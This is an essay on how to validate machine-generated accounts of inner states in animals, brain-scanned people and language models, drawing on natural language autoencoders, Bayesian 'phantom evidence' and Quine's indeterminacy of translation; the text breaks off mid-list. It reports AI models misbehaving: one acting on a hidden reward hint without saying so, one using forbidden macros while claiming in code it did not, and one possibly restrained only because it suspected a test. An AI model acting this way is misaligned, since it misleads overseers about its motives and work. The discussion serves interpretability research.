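# Validating machine interpretations of minds that cannot confirm or deny them

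## Three kinds of inner state that machines now put into words

Researchers now use machine-learning systems to describe in words what an animal's call expresses, what a person sees or imagines, and what a language model represents while it processes text. This work belongs to bioacoustics (the study of animal sound), neuroscience, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), respectively. In all three fields, nobody can observe the state directly to check the description, and the animal, patient or model cannot confirm it either.

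Du and colleagues ran a classifier on hens' calls and linked squawks and alarm calls to distress from heat, according to the review *AI-Powered Vocalization Analysis in Poultry*. In *Mind captioning* (2025), Horikawa used brain scans of people who were only remembering video clips to produce written descriptions of the clips. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a staged scenario in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer. The model declined and voiced no suspicion. A second model, which received the first one's internal activity as input, wrote "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

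In these examples, the machine systems are the interpreters, their outputs are the accounts, and the hen, the person in the scanner and Claude are the subjects. A subject's inner state is whatever it represents or feels at the time. The term does not imply that language models have experiences. For instance, a model represents which language a text is in if its internal numbers carry that information, whether or not the model feels anything.

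### Classifiers and audio models for animal calls

The simpler kind of interpreter for calls is a classifier. Researchers record calls, measure properties such as duration and pitch, and label each call based on the circumstances in which the animal made it. An algorithm then learns which measurements go with which label. *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer, 2025) applied this method to seven hoofed species, including cows, pigs, goats and horses. The researchers took 17 measurements from each call and trained the algorithm to sort calls by valence, meaning whether the emotion behind them was pleasant or unpleasant.

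The algorithm agreed with the labels 89.49% of the time, but 736 of the 904 calls scored were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have reached 81%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, is the fairer measure. It was 83.9%, against 50% for the program that always answered "negative". The team also left out fear and distress to keep very high arousal from dominating the comparison. Valence is harder to hear than arousal. According to the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, arousal tracks the rate and pitch of calls fairly reliably in humans and other mammals, while findings on valence are less clear.

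A newer kind of interpreter answers questions about a recording in free text. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) introduced the first such model built specifically for animal sounds. An audio encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a connecting module passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the training with 44 million pairs of audio and text. Another language model wrote some of that text from sources such as field notes.

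The version they trained on biological categories correctly judged whether an alarm call was present 69.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for begging calls and 82.2% for flight calls. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose audio model with no special training on animals, scored only slightly lower on alarm calls, at 66.8%. Open-ended descriptions remained weak. The team warns that species, behaviours or counts invented by the model could affect scientific and conservation decisions, and recommends that experts check the output.

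A system that distinguishes calls accurately may still miss their purpose. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and elsewhere tested this on toddlers who could not yet talk properly, because adults can at least partly tell what a toddler wants. The children were distressed, calling for a parent or asking for food. The researchers used two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. Both grouped the recordings better than conventional acoustic analysis did, but they sometimes put sounds with different meanings together and separated sounds with the same meaning, according to Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) and the Israeli science site Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026). The sample was too small to show how often such errors occur.

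There is also evidence that some animals attach meanings to their calls. Julie Elie, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has helped identify about 11 call types in zebra finches. *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in experiments the birds confused calls with similar meanings more often than calls that only sounded alike. An interpretation of a finch's call can therefore be right or wrong about its meaning as well as its sound.

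### Decoders for brain activity

Most brain decoders work in two stages, described in *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images. First, a decoder maps the brain signal to features, a list of numbers that summarises the content of a picture or sentence. Then a generator turns those features into a picture or text.

Horikawa's method follows this plan and outputs text. Six people watched video clips while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured blood flow in their brains, a proxy for brain activity. A language model converted written captions of the clips into features, and Horikawa fitted linear equations that predict those features from the scans. To decode a new scan, the method starts with a placeholder that carries no information. It repeatedly masks or inserts words, uses a second language model to fill the gaps,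 and keeps the candidates whose features are closest to those predicted from the scan. After 100 rounds, it has usually produced a description.

The method picked the right clip out of 100 from the description about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The clip is the ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. Horikawa kept the equations linear because a more flexible captioning model can write a well-formed sentence about who did what to whom from features that encode only which objects were present. The relations in that sentence would come from the captioning model, not from the decoded brain activity. This concern applies to every interpreter of this kind.

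Other decoders connect the brain to a language model directly. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) describes a decoder that answers questions about the picture a person saw by projecting brain signals into the space where the model Llama 3.1 8B represents words. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) explains that the developers of a similar system, fMRIFlamingo, blanked out half of the words in the prompt during training to force the language model to rely on the brain signal. Given the full text, a language model can often guess the next word without using the scan.

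That tendency is called the generative prior, meaning what an interpreter would be inclined to output from its training alone, with no signal from the subject. Image generators also have strong priors. Zhang and colleagues caution that a generator can render a photorealistic image that depends only weakly on the brain signal, so sharpness is not evidence of accuracy. Decoders tend to get fine details wrong. *BrainJanus* (2026) uses a single model to turn scans into both text and pictures, and in its examples the objects and layout survive while smaller details degrade.

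### Verbalizers for language models

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before predicting the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It holds much of what the model has computed so far, in a form that people cannot read.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a fixed written instruction that contains a placeholder token, and they replace the numbers that would normally represent that token with the activation. The copy then writes its description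 one token at a time.

An untrained copy writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an ordinary word. The team therefore first trained it on activations paired with text summaries that another Claude model had written. Those summaries were short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizer kept using this format through all its later training. Some features of its output therefore come from the style of those summaries rather than from the activation.

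*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert a single activation into a model with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer on questions and answers and passes it the activations from every position in the text. An activation oracle is also a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. This kind of training requires examples where researchers already know the right answer. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no such examples, because it trains the verbalizer together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description.

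In one of their examples, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to complete whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's account repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. But the account also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

### What the subject can and cannot confirm

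A whale can react to sounds, and researchers can learn a good deal from its reactions, but it cannot tell them whether a call meant alarm. People who watched the situation supply the labels used to train and test a classifier. The 89% accuracy that Lefèvre and colleagues report therefore measures agreement with judgments about context that earlier behavioural studies had supported.

Healthy volunteers can speak, but the people who would gain most from decoding often cannot. Horikawa mentions aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain injury, and a wholly unresponsive patient cannot even signal yes or no. Mental imagery is hard to check even in fluent speakers, because no one else can see an imagined picture. Researchers therefore score the decoder against a stand-in, such as the cue they gave or a picture that the person memorised earlier. Zhang and colleagues compared published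 results for five decoders and found that accuracy was between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. Some of that difference may come from the weaker signal and some from the stand-in, but researchers cannot separate the two effects using the published figures.

Language models, by contrast, answer any question about themselves at length, but training shapes these answers as it does their other outputs, and the answers need not draw on the activation in question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the surrounding instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without this hint, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. In another case, a different Claude model was told not to use macros (stored shortcuts in code), but it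 used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. A model's agreement or disagreement with an account of its inner state is therefore weak evidence about whether the account is correct.

### Confabulation

Confabulation is a fluent, plausible account that does not derive from the state it claims to describe. Psychologists observed it in people long before anyone built a verbalizer. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own choices often come up with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way and mistake it for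 a memory of what happened.

Michael Gazzaniga found a starker case in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known experiment, a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw, while the right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, picked a picture of a shovel. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, yet the patient immediately explained the choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

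In both experiments people confabulated about themselves, whereas an interpreter confabulates about something else. It can easily do so because it has been trained to produce well-formed accounts whatever input it receives. The odd-number test is closer to the stockings experiment, since something influenced the choice but went unmentioned.

The definition depends on where an account comes from, so a confabulated account can still be true. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has read about a person called Alice. Asked which country Alice comes from, a verbalizer might find the answer in the model's activations, or it might recover only her name and supply the country from its own knowledge. If the verbalizer and the model have learned the same facts, the answer is correct either way, but the verbalizer has reported something about the model's knowledge only in the first case.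 Li and colleagues found that, on several sets of factual questions earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, a model given only the text did about as well on average as the best verbalizer, or better.

False accounts tend to stay close to the subject of the text, which makes them harder to spot. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a Joseon dynasty chronicle that did not appear in the passage. The team found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the accounts became more informative.

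### Truths about the input, the state and the process

The researchers could catch those errors because they had the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates three kinds of truth that an account of a model can be meant to capture. The first kind concerns the input and can be settled by reading the conversation. The second concerns the hidden state at a given moment. The third concerns the whole process by which the model turns its input into an output, including what it plans or intends. The same division extends to animals and people.

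| | Animal call | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A hawk flew over | The person watched this clip | The text mentions a carrot |
| Present state | The bird is afraid | The person is picturing the clip | The model takes the scenario for a test |
| Process | The bird is calling to warn its mate | The patient means to refuse treatment | The model plans to end the line with "rabbit" |

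Denamganaï defines the second kind precisely. Suppose two runs of a model on different texts produce exactly the same activation. If a claim is true of one run and false of the other, the activation cannot establish it. An activation therefore establishes only the accounts that are true of every run that could have produced it. In symbols, if A(π) is the set of accounts true of a run π, the activation h establishes the intersection of A(π′) over all runs π′ that yield h. A detail of the text can fall outside this set because the activation may not have kept it. A plan can too, if the model forms it at another layer or at a later word.

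An interpreter whose input includes the conversation can therefore outdo a careful reader only on claims that the conversation leaves open. Questions about the text can expose an interpreter that gets the text wrong, but they cannot show that access to the activations added anything. Denamganaï's own experiments are limited to the text, as the paper acknowledges.

Most of the reported scores belong in the first row of the table. Lefèvre and colleagues scored their classifier against the situation in which an animal called, and Horikawa's success rate measures how often the clip a person had watched was correctly identified. Horikawa came somewhat closer to the second row by using ratings that no hen or whale could give. Volunteers rated how well various captions matched what they had perceived, and the decoded descriptions were closer to the captions that each person had rated highly.

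The bottom row is of most practical interest. Someone caring for an unresponsive patient wants to know the patient's wishes far more than which film was playing. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude's restraint would be reassuring if it held back because blackmail is wrong, but much less so if it held back because it thought the scenario was a test. The transcript could read the same in both cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that they cannot check an account of such a suspicion against ground truth, since the model's beliefs are unobservable, and that their analysis of false claims covers only claims about the text. An NLA might invent motives or plans more or less often than it invents quotations.

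## How much a convincing account proves

When nobody can check an account against the subject's state, readers tend to judge it by how convincing it sounds. In *Phantom Evidence* (2026), Kamitani and Shirakawa, who both study brain decoding, work out how strongly that impression supports the account. Their argument is about generative AI in science generally, but it applies directly to interpreters.

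They start from two statements about an output. T is the statement that the account derives from the subject, and not from the generative prior or some shortcut. C is the statement that the account looks convincing under whatever evaluation people are using. A reader observes C and wants to know T. Bayes' theorem connects them:

odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

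The likelihood ratio is how much more often a convincing account appears when it derives from the subject than when it does not. A ratio of 10 turns even odds that the account derives from the subject into odds of ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numerator is usually close to 1, because a genuine account from a competent interpreter will normally look convincing. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the denominator, and Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative systems, in normal operation, raise it towards the numerator. Training rewards a language model for text that people find fluent and plausible. Unless training also checks the text against the world, it does not discourage plausible text about a state that is not there.

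### Imagined and effective options

People underestimate the denominator because they are impressed by the number of things the system could have produced, which Kamitani and Shirakawa call N. An observer who sees a fitting description treats it as one hit among N possibilities and puts the chance of a lucky hit at 1/N.

But a generator tends to produce a small set of typical outputs, and many of those will seem convincing. If it produces a convincing account one time in 50 with no link to the subject, it effectively has 50 options, however long the text or sharp the picture. In general, the effective number of options k is 1/γ, where γ is the probability that the generator alone produces a convincing output when T is false.

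The observer believes the likelihood ratio is Pr(C | T) × N, when it is Pr(C | T) × k. On a log scale, the gap is log(N/k), which is called phantom evidence. Longer text and higher resolution increase N but not k, so they enlarge the overestimate without adding evidence. The main example is image decoding. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the apparent realism of decoded images to the image generator.

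### Selection and leakage

Researchers can raise the denominator further without any help from the generator. One way is selection, which means trying several analyses and reporting the best. Someone who reads an NLA's descriptions at hundreds of tokens and quotes the most striking one is selecting too. The other way is leakage, in which information about the right answers reaches the interpreter or the scoring method. Kamitani and Shirakawa combine the two in an approximate formula:

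Pr(C | not T) ≈ 1 − (1 − g)^m, where g = (1 − λ)γ + λr

Here m is the effective number of independent analyses, λ is the degree of leakage, from 0 to 1, and r is the probability that a leaked analysis gives a convincing result when T is false. With one analysis and no leakage, the formula reduces to γ.

The running example assumes a million imagined outputs, 50 effective options, 20 analyses, no leakage, and a power of 0.9, meaning that a genuine account looks convincing 90% of the time. γ is therefore 1/50, or 0.02, and the chance that at least one of the 20 analyses looks convincing is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. The table gives the evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, and the probability of T for a reader who started at even odds.

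| What the reader takes into account | Pr(C \| not T) | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million imagined outputs | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 19.8 | over 99.999% |
| 50 effective options | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 | 98% |
| 50 effective options, best of 20 analyses | 0.33 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 73% |

The reader thinks the account provides 19.8 bits of evidence, but it provides 1.4. Mistaking imagined options for effective ones accounts for 14.3 bits of the difference, and selection accounts for about 4. After roughly 35 analyses, a convincing result is more likely than not even when T is false.

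Leakage can remove most of the evidential value that remains. For illustration, if λ is 0.1 and r is 0.5, g rises from 0.02 to 0.068. The best of 20 analyses then looks convincing about 76% of the time even with no link to the subject, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Fixing the analysis in advance deals with selection but not with leakage, which requires independent data.

A large set of successful examples is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because outputs from the same generator and pipeline tend to succeed or fail together. In a simple model with a correlation of 0.1 between results, Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that 1,000 examples provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

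AI also makes selection easier. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes AI agents given the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs. They often reported opposing conclusions, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a benefit of easier analysis. Researchers can run many defensible analyses and measure how much the results vary, where they would once have reported only one.

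### Realism and identification

The same output can provide much stronger or weaker evidence depending on how people judge it. In a second example, Kamitani and Shirakawa imagine an image decoder whose genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and whose spurious ones look realistic 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so looking realistic is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine.

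Now suppose the judge must use the reconstruction to pick the picture the person saw out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones succeed at the chance rate of 1%, the ratio is 90. These rates are assumed, but they show why Horikawa's identification test deserves more weight than the fluency of the descriptions. In that test, the right clip was chosen out of 100 about half the time, which gives a ratio of about 50 if a description unrelated to the scan would succeed only 1% of the time.

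If the wrong candidates in an identification test all come from other categories, a decoder can score well by getting the category alone right. Scoring can also be circular. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis that shares authors with *Phantom Evidence*, reports about 75% accuracy in two-way identification (chance is 50%) when pictures were compared using the same features that had guided the reconstruction. With an independent pixel measure, accuracy was close to chance.

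### Polishing and grading

Developers can respond to doubts about an account by improving its presentation or by asking another model to grade it. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that neither step adds information about the subject. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Information about the subject's state enters at one point, the recording, which may be a sound file, a scan or an activation. The interpreter computes the account from the recording, and a judge bases a verdict on the account. Write S for the state and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then:

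I(S; recording) ≥ I(S; account) ≥ I(S; verdict)

Each step can lose information about S but cannot add any. A better interpreter can preserve more of the information in the recording, but it cannot supply what the recording lacks. Polishing the output can even make it less accurate. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) establishes a trade-off in image restoration, where higher perceptual quality leads to more hallucinated content.

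Model judges have the same limit. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what the same judge could see. In one case, an assistant told a user that its retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this answer. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

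Three judges assessed a collection of labelled claims, with balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not close the gap. Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback could also make answers worse. In a test of instruction following, revising answers on feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

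The improvement with the source is consistent with the theorem, because the inequality holds only when all information about the subject reaches the account and the verdict through the recording. A judge with independent information gets around this limit, and this is the legitimate way to make grading worthwhile. Leakage also gets around it, but then the account can match the right answer even if the interpreter did not extract that answer from the subject's signal.

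The argument also fails, in a different sense, for readers with limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the ciphertext carries as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. A human reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the methods a reader has available, and by that measure processing can create information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a related measure, citing game-playing systems that learn sophisticated strategies from only simple rules. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the more conservative claim that processing only makes existing information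 more usable, and so does not violate the inequality.

This is a good reason to build verbalizers, because people cannot read an activation any more than they can read ciphertext, but it is not a reason to trust a particular description. In textbook RSA, the encryption scheme in the example, anyone can check a proposed plaintext by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the original ciphertext. The closest equivalent for an NLA is the second model, which rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful rebuild proves the description contained enough information to identify the activation, not that it was true.

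### Two invented examples

The goats and invoice examples below, including their numbers, are hypothetical. In the first, a system translates the calls of goats at a feeding trough. For one call it outputs "Move over, that food is mine", and a farmer who was watching agrees that this fits.

Suppose the farmer accepts 90% of translations that derive from the call, but also accepts 60% when researchers secretly give the system a call from another barn, because most of its sentences are about food and pushing. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who began at even odds that a translation derives from the call should be 60% confident once the farmer accepts it. A six-word sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10^18 forms, but because the farmer accepts 60% of translations made from the wrong call, the system effectively has fewer than two options.

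In a harder test, the farmer would match each translation to one of 20 filmed scenes at the same trough. If the farmer matches genuine translations correctly 50% of the time and unrelated ones 5% of the time, a correct match is 10 times as likely with a genuine translation. Confidence then rises to 91%, even though the farmer now gets half the genuine ones wrong. The result would still not establish that the translation is what the goat meant, because the system might have detected agitation in the call and supplied the complaint itself.

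For the second illustration, suppose a language model is asked to approve an invoice. An NLA usually writes four or five short fragments, and here they include "supplier invoice awaiting approval", "formal business tone" and "suspects the invoice is forged". Suppose also that a reader finds 90% of genuine accounts convincing. Accounts of activations from unrelated conversations would convince the reader perhaps 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90. But a model that had only the text of the request might write an equally convincing account 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Only the second comparison bears on whether the NLA detected a suspicion that the text does not reveal.

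Denamganaï found a similar contrast in a real NLA. The experiment scored how well different accounts matched an activation, using the NLA's own rebuilding model. The NLA's account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent alternatives with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time (sample size 35, standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. A ratio based on unrelated accounts would therefore greatly overstate how well an NLA can support a specific claim.

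Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used near misses of a different kind, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to say who lent the book, using either the matching account or the account of the near miss. In NLAs that the team retrained, the matching account typically made the right answer about 3 to 11 times as probable. These accounts therefore carry specific information about the subject, but an account can do that and still be mostly wrong. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims.

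### Objections and limits

Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. Their contribution is to identify where generative AI causes the damage and to propose a quantity to measure.

A critic might object that competent researchers don't assume a chance rate of 1/N, but measure it by shuffling the data and seeing how often their method still succeeds. The paper agrees with this practice, but says that N represents what an audience assumes, and that many such checks are too shallow. A check that tests only the generator misses selection and leakage, so researchers must rerun the whole procedure on shuffled data, including choosing the best result.

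The second half of that reply is more persuasive than the first. Most of the 18.3-bit gap in the running example comes from setting N to a million. With N at 1,000, the gap would be 8.4 bits, while the actual evidence would still be 1.4. The paper itself says that phantom evidence has meaning only relative to a stated baseline, so the measured denominator is the more useful figure to report.

According to the paper, better models will solve the problem only where training ties looking convincing to being true. If developers train a generator against a learned checker that sees only the output, the generator learns to pass the checker, and passing stops being informative. Tools that detect AI-written text don't help either, because they identify where a text came from, not whether it is true, and every account from an interpreter is machine-made anyway.

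Prior odds matter as well, and the authors concede that a flood of spurious outputs would lower them. They also list several limits of their own:

- The numerator is not always near 1. Weak signals and demanding tests both lower it, so researchers should maximise the ratio and not simply minimise the denominator.
- Nobody can count the effective number of analyses uniquely, because it depends on which analyses someone could have tried. A record of what researchers actually ran gives a lower bound.
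- An output with a ratio near 1 can still be useful as a source of hypotheses.
- The image-decoding case comes from the authors' own earlier research, and they selected it from several candidates.

The argument is weakest where people can easily verify a claim independently, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Interpreters have no comparable check for most of the claims people care about.

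### Finding cases where T is false

Judging how much a convincing account proves therefore requires measuring Pr(C | not T), but "not T" covers many situations. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend that researchers state which one they sampled. They also warn that a clean comparison may be impossible when the state causes the features people judge, because removing the state also changes those features.

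Language models are the easiest subjects in this respect. Researchers can rerun a model exactly, swap in another activation, or give the interpreter the text alone, as Li and colleagues did. Comparison cases are much harder to obtain for claims about motive. To test "suspects the invoice is forged", researchers would need the same conversation in a model without that suspicion, and they cannot observe whether a model has it.

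Researchers can replace a brain scan with noise or another person's recording. *BrainBits* (2024) compared two image decoders and one text decoder with random baselines. The text decoder was much closer to its baseline than the image decoders were to theirs, which is less reassuring. It is harder to produce a mental state that differs in only one respect. A volunteer can follow an instruction to stop imagining a scene, but nobody can confirm that the image has gone. An unresponsive patient may not be able to follow the instruction.

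Animals are the hardest case. Silence and unrelated calls are easy to record, but no one can ask a bird to give its alarm call when it isn't afraid. Calls from safer moments also differ in loudness and background noise, and often come from a different individual, so an interpreter could tell them apart without detecting fear. In such cases, Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether they give similar upper limits for the denominator.

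## Whether the data can single out one interpretation

An interpretation can derive entirely from the subject's signal and still be one of several that fit the signal equally well. Controls for the generative prior do not solve this problem, because all the rival interpretations can pass them. A problem is identifiable when the available data fit only one interpretation. Philosophers were debating whether translation is identifiable long before researchers tried to translate whale communication.

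### Radical translation

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate, without an interpreter, the language of a people that no outsider has learned. Quine called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist has to ask questions to test the guess. Suppose the language has three expressions that really mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who volunteers only one expression at a time will never use two of them on the same occasion, so a record of spontaneous speech would suggest that they apply to different situations. The linguist discovers the overlap only by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and seeing whether the speaker agrees. Recordings of animal calls consist almost entirely of volunteered utterances. Researchers cannot ask a whale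 such questions, and the nearest substitute is playing calls to animals.

Quine thought that questioning a speaker could settle a good deal, including which words mean "not", "and" and "or". He treated "There's a rabbit" as an ordinary hypothesis, right or wrong, about what the whole sentence "Gavagai" means. The speaker's answers no longer single out one translation once the linguist divides sentences into words. The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts that are still attached, and pointing at one of these means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", but only after deciding which phrase means "is the same as". If that phrase means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answers fit rabbit stages just as well, because a change in the translation of one expression makes up for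 a change in another.

In his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He thought there was no fact about which translation of these sentences is right, not merely that linguists might never discover it.

A bilingual speaker could not settle which translation is correct, because another bilingual might speak both languages in exactly the same way but pair their sentences differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the argument also applies to what we ourselves mean, which we have to study as someone trying to understand us would. On this view, even a whale that learned English could not confirm a translation of its own calls.

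Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals, and pointed out that a second would require doing the whole translation again. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that nobody has yet formulated the thesis adequately. It also explains that each manual works on its own, but a mixture of the two generally does not fit the facts. If two interpreters of the same animal relied on rival manuals, researchers could not safely mix sentences from the two.

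### "Leopard" or "climb"

Suppose that a species of monkey barks whenever a leopard approaches, and that every monkey on the ground that hears it climbs a tree. One interpreter translates the bark as "leopard" and another as "climb". Both translations fit every recording. Ten thousand more recordings of the same kind would not help us choose between them, and neither would a classifier that recognised the bark without error.

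Researchers need situations in which the presence of a leopard and the usefulness of climbing come apart.

| Situation | If the bark means "leopard" | If the bark means "climb" |
|---|---|---|
| A leopard approaches when the whole group is already high in the trees | The monkeys bark | They stay silent |
| A flood makes the ground unsafe | They do not bark | They bark |
| A leopard approaches where there are no trees | They bark | They stay silent |
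| A monkey high in a tree hears the bark | It searches the ground | It climbs higher or does nothing |

These predictions rest on further assumptions. Someone who translates the bark as "climb" can explain why a monkey barks to a group already in the trees by assuming that it barks by reflex whenever it is frightened, much as Quine's linguist can reinterpret "the same". But researchers can test that assumption, for instance by checking whether a frightened monkey barks when it is alone. If a translation fits the data only with more and more special assumptions, they have good reason to drop it.

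No observation of this kind would separate "leopard" from "leopard stage", because the two always lead to the same predictions. Biologists can reasonably ignore "leopard stage". A more serious possibility is that the monkeys do not distinguish describing a danger from telling others what to do about it. The choice between "leopard" and "climb" would then come from English, and neither translation would be right. Results that matched some predictions from each column would support this possibility.

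### The principle of charity

Quine's linguist needs to know what people believe to find out what they mean, but also needs to know what they mean to find out what they believe. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes how the American philosopher Donald Davidson broke this circle by holding belief constant. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and consistent. If people hold a sentence true whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) describes charity as the only policy available to anyone who wants to understand other people.

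Charity rules out many perverse translations, but it does not settle whether the monkey's call means "leopard" or "climb". The monkey seems sensible on either reading, because it usually tells the truth on the first and usually gives good advice on the second. Charity's two requirements, truth and consistency, can also conflict. Amoretti and colleagues note that an interpreter must sometimes attribute false beliefs to interpret a speaker as rational.

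The principle also assumes a great deal about the subject. Davidson sketches a method that begins with a speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true. The interpreter searches these preferences for an expression that works like "not both" and uses it to define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter then infers from the preferences how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, and links the sentences to events such as rain. A researcher can measure which food a hen prefers, but not which sentences it would prefer to be true.

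Davidson accepted that a creature we could not in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would have nothing that we mean by "thoughts", rather than radically different thoughts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he argued that we have no need to speak of two conceptual schemes when interpretation succeeds, and no grounds for doing so when it fails. He also denied that nonhuman animals have beliefs or desires, a claim that *Davidson on Believers* disputes. Charity is therefore a poor test of a whale translation, because it either presupposes that the whale's mind is like ours or implies that the whale has no thoughts to misread.

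Davidson also argued that a typed conversation can show whether a machine handles grammar correctly, but not whether it means anything, because the questioner cannot see which things in the world cause its answers. He held that knowing a computer's program or an animal's neurophysiology may show that the system represents some information, but does not by itself justify saying that the system has that information. By the same reasoning, researchers could decode information about a face from a patient's brain scan without establishing that the patient is thinking about the face.

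A language model used as an interpreter applies something like charity automatically, because its generative prior favours coherent, humanlike accounts of any subject.

### Translation without parallel texts

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion mathematically in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. All four authors worked with Project CETI, which studies sperm whale communication. They asked whether a system could learn to translate by observation alone, with no examples of whale messages paired with English.

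"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines the correct translation of a whale's message as whatever a mermaid fluent in both languages would produce. If English has no words for the message, the mermaid might offer only "(something about echolocation)". The learner receives m whale texts, x₁ to xₘ, a family Θ of candidate translators, and a prior ρ that scores how plausible each English text is as a translation. A language model could help supply this prior. The learner chooses the translator f in Θ that maximises the joint plausibility of its outputs, ρ(f(x₁)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)). The translator's error is the share of whale texts on which it differs from the mermaid.

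The main results rest on four assumptions:

- Different source texts always have different translations.
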